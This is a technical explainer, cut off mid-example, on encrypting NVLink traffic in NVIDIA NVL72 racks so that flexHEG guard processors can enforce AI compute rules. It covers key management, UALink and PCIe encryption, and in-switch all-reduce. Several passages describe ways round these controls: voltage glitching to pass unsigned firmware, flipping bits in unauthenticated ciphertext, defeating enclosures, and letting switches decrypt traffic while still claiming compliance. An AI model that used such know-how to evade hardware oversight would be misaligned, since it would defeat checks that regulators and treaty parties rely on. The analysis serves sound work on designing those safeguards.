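# Hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption through NVLink switches in governed accelerator racks

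## Racks, switches and guard processors

The NVL72 is a data-centre rack made by the American chip company NVIDIA. Its 72 AI accelerators share one internal network. An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for AI models, and NVIDIA's are graphics processing units (GPUs). NVLink connects the accelerators, and chips called NVLink switches forward traffic between them. Companies use these racks to train and run large AI models.

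Some AI governance researchers want to use that hardware to enforce rules. They would put a separate security chip, called a guard processor, next to the accelerator to check what the owner does with it and block what the rules forbid. A guard processor can only check the data that reaches it. Inside an NVL72, the accelerators exchange data through the switches, so it matters whether a switch handles readable data or only ciphertext, which nobody can read without a secret key. Engineers can encrypt this traffic hop by hop, so that every switch decrypts it, or end to end, so that no switch does.

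### Inside the rack

NVIDIA introduced the design in 2024 with its Blackwell generation of accelerators, as the GB200 NVL72. According to NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide*, the rack contains 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. A compute tray is a flat server that slides into the rack. It carries four accelerators and two Grace CPUs, the general-purpose processors that start programs and send work to the accelerators. A switch tray holds two NVLink switch chips and no accelerators, and it runs its own operating system.

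All NVLink connections leave the trays at the rear and run through cable cartridges within the rack, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. The trade publication DCD reported at launch that the rack had 5,000 cables totaling two miles, in *Nvidia announces liquid cooled GB200 NVL72 system with 72 Blackwell GPUs*. NVIDIA puts the rack's power draw at about 120 kilowatts, and the accelerators and switch chips need liquid cooling.

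The compute trays connect to everything outside the rack through separate network cards. NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* lists four ConnectX-7 cards per tray, which connect to the InfiniBand or Ethernet network between racks, and two BlueField-3 cards, which connect to storage, the company's wider network and the systems that manage the rack. The whole rack therefore has 72 ConnectX-7 cards, one for each accelerator, and 36 BlueField-3 cards, which matches the specifications on NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* page. The newer GB300 version has 72 ConnectX-8 cards and 18 BlueField-3 cards, according to NVIDIA's *Node Configurations*. The switch trays have small management ports, through which software controls the NVLink network and collects measurements from it.

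Data sent to an accelerator in the same rack leaves through the back of the compute tray, passes through a switch chip and enters the receiving accelerator's tray without going through a network card. Data sent to another rack normally goes out through a ConnectX card.

### Why large models need constant exchange

A large model does not fit on one accelerator. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis lists 186 gigabytes of usable memory per accelerator in *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of five accelerators even before they store any working data. NVLink makes it practical to spread such a model across accelerators because it lets them access each other's memory directly, as NVIDIA explains in its documentation.

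Engineers divide the work among accelerators in several ways, often in combination, and each way produces traffic. They can split the large matrix multiplications within a layer of the model, so that each accelerator computes only part of the layer's result. The accelerators then have to combine their parts before the next layer can begin, and this happens many times for every word the model generates. In training, engineers also run several copies of the model on different batches of examples. At each step, the copies have to average their gradients, the corrections computed from the examples, so that the copies stay identical.

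The heaviest demand comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The experts sit on different accelerators, so each token's data must travel to its experts and back at every such layer, and the destinations depend on the text. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026), an article on the successor to Blackwell, gives this traffic as a main reason for the design of the switches. NVIDIA describes the traffic as frequent and bursty, says any accelerator may need to reach any other, and warns that accelerators sit idle when bandwidth falls short. NVIDIA sells the switches, but SemiAnalysis also credits the internal network for the rack's strength in serving these models, because it lets the experts spread over dozens of chips without InfiniBand or Ethernet.

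The traffic within the rack is the most useful for a guard processor to inspect because it carries the intermediate results of the computation, but it is also the most sensitive to delay.

### Links and switch chips

Each Blackwell accelerator has 18 NVLink links, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes this wiring for the GB200 rack, and NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes it for the GB300.

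The bandwidth figures match this layout. Each link carries 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in both directions combined, according to the table of NVLink generations in *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, an article on the German hardware site Hardwareluxx. Eighteen links give each accelerator 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s), and 72 accelerators total 129.6 TB/s, which NVIDIA rounds to 130.

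The rack has 72 × 18 = 1,296 links, so each of the 18 switch chips takes 72 of them, one from each accelerator. A switch tray has two chips and takes 144 links. At 50 GB/s per link in each direction, a tray carries 7.2 TB/s each way, or 57.6 terabits per second. NVIDIA's user guide gives the same figure, and although its wording is unclear about whether the figure applies to one tray or all nine, it must apply to one.

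NVLink is 18 times faster than 400-gigabit Ethernet when both are measured in one direction. NVIDIA says it is 36 times faster, but seems to have compared NVLink's total for both directions, 1.8 TB/s, with Ethernet's 50 GB/s in one direction.

Two features of this wiring matter for governance: any two accelerators can exchange data through any one of the 18 switch chips, giving them 18 parallel routes, and each chip links directly to all 72 accelerators. The wiring does not divide the rack into compartments, so keeping some accelerators apart from others requires something other than the cables. Even one link between an accelerator and a switch chip carries 50 GB/s each way, as much as the accelerator's 400-gigabit network card.

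Vera Rubin, the successor generation, keeps the 72 accelerators and doubles the number of switch chips to 36. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced 3.6 TB/s for each accelerator and 260 TB/s for the rack. Those figures still circulate, but NVIDIA's product page now gives 3 TB/s and 216 TB/s. NVIDIA made the change between 1 and 11 September 2026 without explaining it, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Hardwareluxx says the cause was reportedly trouble with signal quality at the higher speed.

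| | GB200 NVL72 (Blackwell) | Vera Rubin NVL72, as announced | Vera Rubin NVL72, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Switch chips | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| NVLink links per accelerator | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| Bandwidth per accelerator, both directions | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Bandwidth of the whole rack | 130 TB/s | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |

Hardwareluxx reports 36 links per accelerator. That count fits the Blackwell pattern, in which each accelerator has one link to every switch chip, since there are 36 switch chips and a single hop between any two accelerators.

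### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed plan for guard processors is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), set out the idea. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie and Aarne (2025), then described the engineering options. It is the second part of a three-part study that the British research agency ARIA commissioned.

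Two rival countries might agree to limit some kind of AI development, but neither would let the other's inspectors read its code and data, and there may be no third party that both accept. A chip that checks the rules locally could issue a signed certificate of compliance without revealing the details. Both sides would have to trust the chip, so its design would be open source, and the chip would accept new rules only when an agreed number of parties had signed the update.

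Petrie and colleagues list many rules that a guard processor might enforce. It could cap the total computation or dataset size of a training run. It could also require a valid licence for computations above a certain size, require safety evaluations during large training runs, or let model weights (the learned parameters) leave only in encrypted form, for use on other guarded devices. A simpler fallback rule would limit how many accelerators can work together as one cluster.

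Several of these rules apply to groups of accelerators. A cap on a training run limits the total computation done by many chips, and a limit on cluster size can't be enforced without knowing which chips exchange data. As Petrie and Aarne point out, each accelerator on its own may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. To identify which job an accelerator is working on, a guard needs information about the source and destination of its data.

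The hardware has two main parts, a guard processor and a secure enclosure. The guard processor, which Petrie and Aarne call the "guarantee processor", monitors the accelerator and applies the rules. The enclosure surrounds both the accelerator and the guard processor to stop an owner from opening the box and cutting the guard out. A tamper-evident enclosure, which records a break-in for inspectors to find later, is enough for verifying what happened. To prevent forbidden use, the enclosure also has to disable the accelerator permanently when somebody breaks in, for instance by sending a voltage surge through the chip. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at a cost per device that they find hard to estimate.

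The enclosure could surround a single chip, a tray or an entire rack. In an NVL72, this choice determines whether the NVLink cables run inside the enclosure or outside it, where an attacker might tap them.

A guard that only sits beside the accelerator depends on measurements that an owner might falsify. To avoid this, Petrie and Aarne favour an "interlock", a component on the accelerator's data path. In the full version, all data and instructions enter the accelerator through the interlock, so the guard can both watch the flow and stop it. Nobody then has to trust the accelerator's internal workings or persuade its manufacturer to reveal them.

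An interlock has to keep up with the path it sits on, and paths closer to the chip are faster. For the H100, an NVIDIA accelerator of the generation before Blackwell, Petrie and Aarne give roughly 3 TB/s to the accelerator's memory, 0.9 TB/s over NVLink and 0.128 TB/s over PCIe, the slower connection that leads towards the outside network. Blackwell's NVLink is twice as fast as the H100's. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic, at 900 GB/s and about 75 operations per byte, would take 6.75 × 10¹³ operations per second, or some 3% of the chip's computing capacity. This is an order-of-magnitude figure, and they note that dedicated circuits might do better. An easier version of the interlock would leave the encryption to other hardware and only read the data as it passed through a buffer.

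They say an interlock could sit on the accelerator die, on a small chip beside it, in the memory, or in a separate relay or switch. For existing hardware they prefer the network card, because a third party could replace it without NVIDIA's help. They note that Amazon already fits its own cards in its NVL72 systems. But the network card is not on the NVLink path. In an NVL72, traffic leaving for other racks would pass through a guard there, but traffic among the 72 accelerators would not, so the guard's position has to be considered separately for these racks.

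FlexHEG remains a proposal. The 2024 report accompanied an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Petrie and colleagues said this version would not meet all their security requirements. By April 2025 there was also a prototype that measured the accelerator's power consumption at high resolution from the outside, without sitting on the data path.

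Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. But they estimate that accelerators with guards built in by the manufacturer would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from the day a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started in October 2026, this would happen in mid-2030 at the earliest. Retrofitted parts could be quicker, which explains much of the interest in the network card.

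### Keys, encryption and attestation

FlexHEG relies on a handful of standard security techniques, and so do NVIDIA's own protections.

A key is a secret number that controls who can read a message. In symmetric encryption, the sender and the receiver hold the same key. This is fast enough for bulk data, but they must first agree on a key without anyone else learning it. Public-key cryptography solves that problem. Each device has a private key, which it never reveals, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. Only the holder of the private key can read what a sender encrypts with the public key. The private key can also sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Public-key operations are slow, so devices normally use them only to agree on a session key, a temporary symmetric key for one period of communication.

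Petrie and Aarne would form a cluster of accelerators in this way:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which.
2. Each guard processor looks up the public keys of the devices to which its accelerator will send. It can take them from a local table, or it can ask an outside authority, which has to approve the connection first.
3. The guard picks a random session key and loads it into the encryption hardware on its outgoing path.
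4. It sends that session key to each approved receiver, under the receiver's public key.
5. The receiving guards decrypt the session key, check the approval again if the rules call for it, and load the key into the hardware on their incoming path.

An accelerator whose guard never got the key receives only ciphertext. Controlling the keys therefore determines which accelerators can work together, and it also reveals the shape of the cluster to the guards. Because AI workloads often send the same data to many receivers, Petrie and Aarne give each sender one key for all of its receivers. They acknowledge that this is a weakness, since an attacker who breaks into a single receiver can read everything the sender transmits under that key and forge messages from that sender.

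Authenticated encryption hides data and reveals any change to it. The usual method is AES-GCM. The AES part turns a key, a counter and a nonce (a number used only once) into a stream of random-looking bits, which the hardware combines with the data. The hardware can prepare this stream before the data arrives, so the delay is small. The GCM part adds a short tag. If anybody changes the message on the way, the receiver's calculation will not match the tag, and the receiver will reject the message. The nonce must be new each time because repeating it even once under the same key could let an attacker work out secret key material.

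This encryption protects data in transit, but a chip has to decrypt data to compute with it. Confidential computing protects data at that stage by creating an area in the processor, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator cannot access. NVIDIA has extended these environments from CPUs to its accelerators. A customer uses confidential computing to keep secrets from the company that runs the machine, whereas a guard processor enforces a rule on the machine's owner. Petrie and Aarne note that a trusted execution environment makes it harder to falsify the record of a computation, but does not stop a developer from running other software that contains no checks.

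Attestation is how a device proves what it is. It sends a signed report of its identity, firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) and configuration, and the recipient checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The report is reliable only if the hardware is secure. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment when it checks the signature on its firmware. On a chip without defences, this can let unauthorised firmware pass the check. Genuine firmware can also have flaws, which a valid signature does not reveal.

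In security engineering, a trust boundary encloses all the components that have to behave correctly for a claim to hold. For the claim that a certain group of eight accelerators exchanged data only with each other, the boundary always includes the guard processors and their enclosures. It also includes the NVLink switches if they hold the keys to the traffic.

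## Hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption defined

Whether an NVLink switch holds the keys to the traffic depends on where encryption starts and stops. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the networks that join accelerators into one system, defines an endpoint as an addressable participant that acts as the source or destination of a transaction. A switch only forwards transactions, so it is not an endpoint. A hop is the link between two neighbouring devices. A message between two accelerators in an NVL72 crosses one switch, so it makes two hops.

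In hop-by-hop encryption, the devices at the two ends of each link share a key for that link. Every switch decrypts incoming data and encrypts it again for the next link. In end-to-end encryption, only the sending and receiving endpoints hold the key, and the switch forwards ciphertext.

Writers on AI security also use "end-to-end" in other senses. In the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI systems, it means keeping data from the host computer. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, use it to mean protecting data in storage, in transit and during computation. The term alone therefore isn't evidence that a switch can't read the traffic.

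### One message in three cases

Suppose accelerator A has computed its part of a layer and is writing the result to accelerator B's memory. A puts the numbers into a packet as the payload and adds a header in front with the sender's ID, the receiver's ID, the type of operation, the memory address and the length. The packet travels over one of A's 18 links to a switch chip, which looks up the receiver's ID and sends the packet out through the port that leads to B. B then writes the numbers to its memory.

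Without encryption, the switch and anyone who taps either cable can read the whole packet and change it. Links normally carry a checksum, but it only catches accidental errors. It involves no secret, so an attacker who alters the packet can calculate a new checksum to match.

With hop-by-hop encryption, A shares one key with the switch, and the switch shares another with B. A encrypts the packet under the first key and adds an authentication tag. Someone tapping the cable between A and the switch sees only ciphertext, and if they change the packet, the tag check fails at the switch. A can encrypt even the receiver's ID, because the switch decrypts it before choosing a port. The switch can then read the whole packet. It encrypts the packet under the second key, calculates a new tag and sends both to B. If the switch changes the numbers before re-encrypting the packet, the new tag will match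 the changed numbers and B will accept them. B's check only proves that nobody altered the packet after it left the switch.

With end-to-end encryption, A and B share a key that the switch does not have. A encrypts the payload, leaves the receiver's ID readable and calculates the tag over both. The switch can read the ID and forward the packet, but if it changes the ID or the payload, B's check fails. The switch can still drop or delay the packet, or deliver it to accelerator C, which does not have the key. It can also send the same packet again later. To detect this, both endpoints count their messages, and B decrypts with its own count instead of one supplied in the packet, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, so a repeated packet fails the check.

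The switch also exposes which accelerators exchange data, when, and how much. In a mixture-of-experts model, the destinations depend on the text, so this pattern can reveal something about the text even when the payload is unreadable.

| | No encryption | Hop-by-hop | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cable tap can read the payload | Yes | No | No |
| A cable tap can alter it undetected | Yes | No | No |
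| The switch can read the payload | Yes | Yes | No |
| The switch can alter it undetected | Yes | Yes | No |
| Routing fields are readable on the cable | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Routing fields are readable in the switch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries on alteration assume that the sender adds a tag and the receiver checks it, but some systems make this optional. Flipping one bit of AES-GCM ciphertext flips the same bit in the decrypted data. If the tag isn't checked, an attacker who knows the packet's layout can turn 0.3 into −0.3 by flipping the sign bit, without decrypting anything. Nertney and Mandakolathur understate the risk for AES-GCM without the tag when they call it "highly improbable" that changing encrypted traffic would have a determinable result.

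### What "encrypted NVLink" leaves open

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in one of Blackwell's modes "the NVLINK pathway is also encrypted". A reader cannot tell from a statement like this where the data is decrypted, who controls the keys or which components a user has to trust.

If each of the 1,296 links in an NVL72 had its own key and flawless authenticated encryption, someone who tapped every cable in the rack would get only ciphertext. But each of the 18 switch chips would decrypt all the data it received, up to 3.6 TB per second (50 GB from each of the 72 accelerators). Together the chips would handle everything the accelerators send one another, so an attacker who controlled them could read it all, even though the operator could truthfully say that every link was encrypted.

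Companies deliberately use hop-by-hop encryption on ordinary networks. MACsec, a standard for protecting Ethernet links, encrypts each link separately. Extreme Networks, a network equipment maker, notes that this allows deep packet inspection, in which a device along the route examines the contents of the traffic. A company that scans its own network for malware wants its switches to be able to do this.

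Security rules can leave the same gap. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires accelerators that handle protected model weights to encrypt everything they send over NVLink, UALink or similar connections. The requirement's stated aim is to prevent interception from the physical interconnect. Hop-by-hop encryption prevents interception on the cables, so a company could argue that it complies even if its switches decrypt every packet.

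Who controls the keys is a separate question from where decryption happens. If the operator's software chooses an end-to-end key and loads it into A and B, the operator can keep a copy or give one to the switch. The traffic would then be readable in transit, although it is nominally end-to-end encrypted. The trust boundary therefore has to include whatever sets the keys, even if no data passes through it.

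Whether users must trust the switch also depends on what someone wants to claim. With end-to-end encryption and authentication tags, users don't have to trust the switch to keep the data secret or unaltered, but they still depend on it to deliver the packets.

### PCI Express as a published model

PCI Express (PCIe) connects CPUs to accelerators, network cards and other devices, sometimes through switches. Its standard offers both kinds of encryption under one name, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which makes it a useful model for NVLink. *Introducing PCIe's Integrity and Data Encryption Feature (IDE)* (2023), by the chip-design company Cadence, describes both types. Link IDE creates a secure channel within one link. Selective IDE creates one between two devices that need not share a link, and its packets can pass through switches.

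If a CPU reaches an accelerator through a switch, Link IDE needs one key between the CPU and the switch and another between the switch and the accelerator. Encryption ends at the switch's ports, so the data is readable inside the switch. With Selective IDE, the CPU and the accelerator share a key that the switch doesn't have.

PCIe IDE uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys and a 96-bit tag, according to *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)*, which Intel engineers Makaram and Harriman (2021) prepared for the consortium that maintains the related CXL standard. It encrypts a packet's payload but leaves the header readable, and the tag covers both. A switch can therefore forward a Selective IDE packet without decrypting it, which engineers call flow-through. NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on this. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that a PCIe switch between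 the CPU and a Blackwell accelerator should support flow-through for the direct encrypted connection to work.

Before any encrypted data flows, the software that sets up the connection checks the device's certificate, has the device sign a random number and reads its attestation report. It then opens a protected session with the device and loads the IDE keys through that session.

Makaram and Harriman count this software and the encryption circuits at both ends among the trusted components. They consider attackers who attach equipment to a link to read, change, insert or replay traffic. They exclude denial of service, so IDE is not meant to prevent a switch from refusing to deliver packets.

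CXL (Compute Express Link) is an example of a standard that can encrypt every link but still rely on a trusted switch. It lets processors and devices access each other's memory over PCIe's physical connections. Its ordinary device traffic follows the PCIe rules, with both types of IDE. For memory traffic, the CXL 2.0 specification offers only Link IDE. Every switch on the path must implement it, and Makaram and Harriman list the switch as a trusted component. Because the switch decrypts memory traffic, CXL can encrypt all but 32 bits of the header on the cable.

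NVLink also carries reads and writes to other chips' memory, so its traffic resembles CXL's memory traffic more than ordinary PCIe packets. This resemblance is a reason not to assume end-to-end encryption, though it doesn't show which method NVIDIA uses.

CXL also has two settings for when the receiver checks the tag. In containment mode, the receiver waits for the tag before it releases the data, and one tag covers five flits, the fixed-size units in which CXL sends data. In skid mode, one tag covers up to 128 flits, and the receiver can use the data before the check. This reduces delay and uses less bandwidth, but the chip may have computed with altered data by the time it detects the change. After a failed check, the receiver drops all further protected traffic until the link resets.

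End-to-end encryption schemes also differ in how much of the header a switch can read. PCIe leaves all of it readable. Ultra Ethernet, a standard for AI networks, encrypts the transport headers along with the payload, according to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025). Switches can still route packets by address because Ultra Ethernet runs over the standard Internet Protocol, but the readable headers reveal less about what each packet is for.

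### Counting the keys

An NVL72 with hop-by-hop encryption needs 1,296 keys, one for each link. End-to-end encryption needs 2,556 keys (72 × 71 / 2) if each pair of accelerators shares one, or 72 if each sender has one, as in Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design. The table's figures are for a rack in which every accelerator may communicate with every other and traffic spreads evenly over the switches.

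| | One key per link | One key per pair | One key per sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of encryption | Hop-by-hop | End-to-end | End-to-end |
| Keys in the rack | 1,296 | 2,556 | 72 |
| Keys held by each accelerator | 18 | 71 | 72 |
| Keys held by each switch chip | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic exposed by one lost key | One link, or 1/18 of what one accelerator sends and receives | Everything between two accelerators | Everything one accelerator sends |

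These figures count one key for both directions of a link or pair. CXL uses a separate key for each direction, and doing the same here would double the number of keys to 2,592 for links and 5,112 for pairs. Separate keys make it easier to avoid repeating a nonce, since two devices that encrypt under the same key could pick the same nonce.

An attacker who steals the key shared by two accelerators also needs the ciphertext to read their traffic. That traffic can take 18 routes, so a tap on one cable would expose only about an eighteenth of it. An attacker who has the key and can insert packets can also forge them, because the same key is used to check and produce authentication tags.

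The comparison changes when an attacker takes over a whole device. With link keys, a compromised switch chip exposes an eighteenth of the rack's traffic. With link keys or pair keys, a compromised accelerator exposes only its own traffic. The sender-key scheme uses the fewest keys, but each accelerator holds the keys of every accelerator that sends to it, so a single compromised accelerator could expose everything that all 72 send.

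Suppose the rules divide the rack into nine groups of eight accelerators. With pair keys, the guards hand out 28 keys per group, 252 in all, and the other 2,304 are never created. With sender keys, each key goes to seven receivers instead of 71, and a compromised accelerator exposes only its own group. The division doesn't change the link keys. Every accelerator still needs an encrypted link to every switch chip, which takes 1,296 keys, and the switches' forwarding settings alone determine which accelerators can communicate.

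A guard processor that controls end-to-end keys can therefore enforce the grouping without trusting the switches. If it controls only the key on its own accelerator's links, it can cut the accelerator off from a switch, but it can't stop the switch from sending the accelerator's data to the wrong receiver.

End-to-end keys are harder to manage because the endpoints must count their messages. On a single link, packets arrive in order, so both sides can count them. Across 18 parallel routes, one packet can overtake another, so each pair of endpoints needs either a separate count for each route or a number inside every packet. With sender keys, no receiver gets all the sender's messages, so the sender must either keep a separate count for each receiver or include the number in each packet. Sending the number takes some bandwidth, and the receiver must still reject numbers it has already accepted.

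### Where UALink's keys end

UALink is an open standard for connecting accelerators through switches, and a rival to NVLink. AMD, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and other companies back it through the UALink Consortium. Version 1.0, released in April 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one system, called a pod. *UALink 200G 1.0 Specification Overview* (Onufryk, Kalyanasundharam and Petersen, 2025) describes a single layer of switches that routes packets by source and destination ID.

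*Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes UALinkSec, the UALink consortium's encryption, as end-to-end, from one accelerator through the switch to another. It covers requests, read responses and write responses, but the switch still has to read the 10-bit ID it uses to route each packet. Kalyanasundharam works at AMD and co-chairs the consortium's technical task force.

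UALinkSec is meant to stop an attacker with physical access from reading or changing traffic on the cables and in the switches. With confidential computing, it also protects a customer's data from the data centre's operator and from other customers in the same pod. It protects against changes only if the customer also turns on authentication. Synopsys' *UALinkSec_200 Security Module*, a product page for a circuit design sold to chipmakers, confirms that encryption is mandatory and authentication is optional. Without authentication, a UALink switch couldn't read the payload but could flip bits in it undetected.

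The customer's trusted execution environment configures UALinkSec. This is a problem if a guard processor has to check the customer, because end-to-end encryption under the customer's keys hides the traffic from both the switch and a guard on the path. To enforce a limit on cluster size, the guard would need to issue or approve the keys.

Accounts of version 1.0 conflict on whether the encryption keys end at the switch. Shukla (2026), in *Four Ways UALink 2.0 Advances AI Scale Up*, an article for Synopsys, puts the encryption "at the link level", which would normally mean that the keys end there. Kalyanasundharam's account is more convincing, because he helped lead the technical work and because keys that ended at the switch would leave the data readable in equipment run by the company that UALinkSec should keep out. Shukla also writes that version 1.0 left combined operations, such as adding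 up gradients from many accelerators, entirely to software, so its switches had no need to read the data. The UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 Specification* (2025) would settle the matter, but the consortium releases it only for internal evaluation under a licence.

Version 2.0 gives some keys to the switches. It divides a pod into virtual pods, one for each customer's group of accelerators. Each virtual pod has its own keys, which the system can replace during a long training run. According to Shukla, a switch that only forwards data leaves it untouched. But version 2.0 also lets switches carry out combined operations, which require the switch to decrypt the incoming data, process it and encrypt it again. This makes the switch a trusted component, and the specification sets out how to authenticate it.

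UALink therefore encrypts ordinary messages between accelerators, and combined operations between each accelerator and the switch. Shukla does not explain whether the two kinds of traffic use separate keys. If they shared one, a switch that took part in a combined operation could also read the messages it was only supposed to forward. The consortium released version 2.0 before hardware for version 1.0 had reached the market, according to *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects*, so customers had not yet used either design.

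## Switches that compute on the traffic they carry

NVIDIA's switches have been able to process data as well as forward it since Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. The most important operation is all-reduce, which adds up values held by many accelerators and returns the total to each of them. Doing this in the switch conflicts with end-to-end encryption, as UALink 2.0's combined operations do.

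### All-reduce in a ring

Suppose eight accelerators each hold a list of a million numbers. After an all-reduce, all eight hold the same new list, in which each number is the sum of the eight numbers at that position in the original lists. In training, the lists contain gradients. When accelerators split a layer between them, the lists contain their partial results. A typical layer split this way involves two all-reduces, according to *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2026).

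Jiang and colleagues found that all-reduce took up to 49% of prompt-processing time and up to 19% of answer-generation time on eight H200s, which are Hopper accelerators, even with the additions done in the switch. Their system was handling few requests at once. Aimuyo, Gandhi and Kozyrakis (2026) found in *Purlin* that communication of all kinds took 30–32% of the total time on eight older A100s, whose switches can't add.

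Without help from the switch, accelerators often pass the data around a ring. With three accelerators, A, B and C, each splits its list into three chunks. A sends its first chunk to B, which adds its own first chunk and sends the sum to C. C adds its own and now has the total for that chunk. The second and third chunks travel around the ring at the same time from different starting points, so after two steps each accelerator has the total for one chunk. The totals then travel around the ring for two more steps, until every accelerator has all three.

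With N accelerators, each of the two phases takes N − 1 steps, and at every step an accelerator sends 1/N of its list. In total it sends 2(N − 1)/N times the list, which is 1.75 times for eight accelerators and 1.97 times for 72. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) uses the same term in its estimate of the time a ring takes:

time = 2(N − 1) × delay per step + 2(N − 1)/N × list size / bandwidth

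The second part dominates for long lists and the first part for short ones. The first part grows from 14 steps with eight accelerators to 142 with 72.

A ring works with end-to-end encryption because the accelerators do all the adding. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how, at each step, the receiver decrypts the incoming chunk, checks its tag, adds its own numbers and encrypts the sum for the next accelerator. The switch carries only ciphertext, but each accelerator has to encrypt and decrypt a chunk at every step.

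### NVLink SHARP

NVLink SHARP, or NVLS, moves the additions into the switch. According to NVIDIA, the Hopper generation's switch chip has circuits that add integers and several kinds of floating-point numbers, and it can manage up to 128 groups of accelerators in parallel. *TokenWeave* (2025) notes that Blackwell systems have these circuits too.

Jiang and colleagues describe an NVLS all-reduce in four stages:

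1. The accelerators wait until all the input is ready.
2. Each accelerator takes charge of 1/N of the list and issues a special read instruction for that part. The switch copies the request to every accelerator in the group, adds up the numbers they send back and returns the total to the accelerator that asked.
3. That accelerator writes its total back to the switch, which copies it to the whole group.
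4. The accelerators wait until all the writes have arrived.

Ideally, each accelerator would send its list once and receive the total once. *Flare* (2021), a design for switches that perform the addition, describes this as a twofold saving over a ring. With NVLS, each of N accelerators sends slightly more, 1 + 1/N times its list, because every total goes down to one accelerator and back up before the switch distributes it. That is 1.125 times the list for eight accelerators and 1.01 times for 72.

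The measured gain of NVLS over the ring depends on message size. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) compared the two methods within one server, using NVIDIA's communication library. NVLS reached 479 GB/s, 20% more than the ring's 398 GB/s. For a small, 64-kilobyte message, NVLS took 8.8 microseconds and the ring took 24.

### Why a switch can't add AES-GCM ciphertexts

AES-GCM encrypts data by combining it with a random-looking stream of bits using XOR. XOR flips each data bit where the stream has a 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Unlike ordinary addition, it doesn't carry from one bit to the next.

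Suppose two accelerators hold the 8-bit numbers 5 and 7, and their streams are 200 and 100. XORing each number with its stream gives the ciphertexts 205 and 99. The switch adds these modulo 256, starting again from 0 after 255, and gets 48. If the accelerators had held 4 and 0 instead, the ciphertexts would have been 204 and 100, and the switch would also have got 48. The correct total is 12 in the first case and 4 in the second, so even someone who knows both streams can't work out the total from the switch's result.

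Authentication tags are a second problem, because the tags on the two incoming messages aren't valid for the sum of the messages, and the switch can't produce a new tag without the key.

### Multicast needs only copying

NVLS also includes multicast, in which an accelerator sends a message once and the switch delivers copies to several receivers. Jiang and colleagues point out that the switch doesn't need to understand data that it only copies. It could therefore copy ciphertext if all the receivers had the sender's key. The flexHEG scheme of one key per sender would allow this. With a separate key for each pair of accelerators, every receiver needs a different ciphertext, so the switch can't send them all the same copy. The tag also limits what the switch may change. If the switch had to rewrite the memory address for each receiver, the tag couldn't cover the address.

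NVIDIA's *3x Faster AllReduce with NVSwitch and TensorRT-LLM MultiShot* describes an all-reduce that uses multicast but leaves the additions to the accelerators. Each accelerator is responsible for summing one part of the list. In the first step, it receives the other accelerators' values for that part and adds them to its own. In the second, it multicasts the result to the others. This takes two steps however many accelerators take part, and NVIDIA says it can be nearly three times faster than a ring, mainly for small messages.

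The table gives the traffic per accelerator as a multiple of the list, first for eight accelerators and then for 72.

| | Ring | MultiShot | NVLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds | Accelerators | Accelerators | Switch |
| Sent | 1.75 / 1.97 | 1 / 1 | 1.125 / 1.01 |
| Received | 1.75 / 1.97 | 1.88 / 1.99 | 1.125 / 1.01 |
| Works with end-to-end AES-GCM | Yes | Yes, with one key per sender | No |

NVIDIA puts MultiShot's combined sending and receiving at twice the size of the list, but the steps it describes add up to 2.88 times the list's size for eight accelerators. Since NVLink carries data in both directions at once, the busier direction determines how long a transfer takes. MultiShot therefore saves time on small messages but hardly any on large ones. Only addition in the switch reduces the traffic in both directions.

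In principle, encryption prevents the switch from performing reductions but not multicast. NVIDIA's confidential mode for Blackwell turns off both, according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026).

### Adding masked numbers

A switch can add hidden numbers if the accelerators hide them by addition instead of XOR. This is called additive masking. Take 5 and 7 again, with masks of 200 and 100, and do all the arithmetic modulo 256:

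- The first accelerator sends 5 + 200 = 205, and the second sends 7 + 100 = 107.
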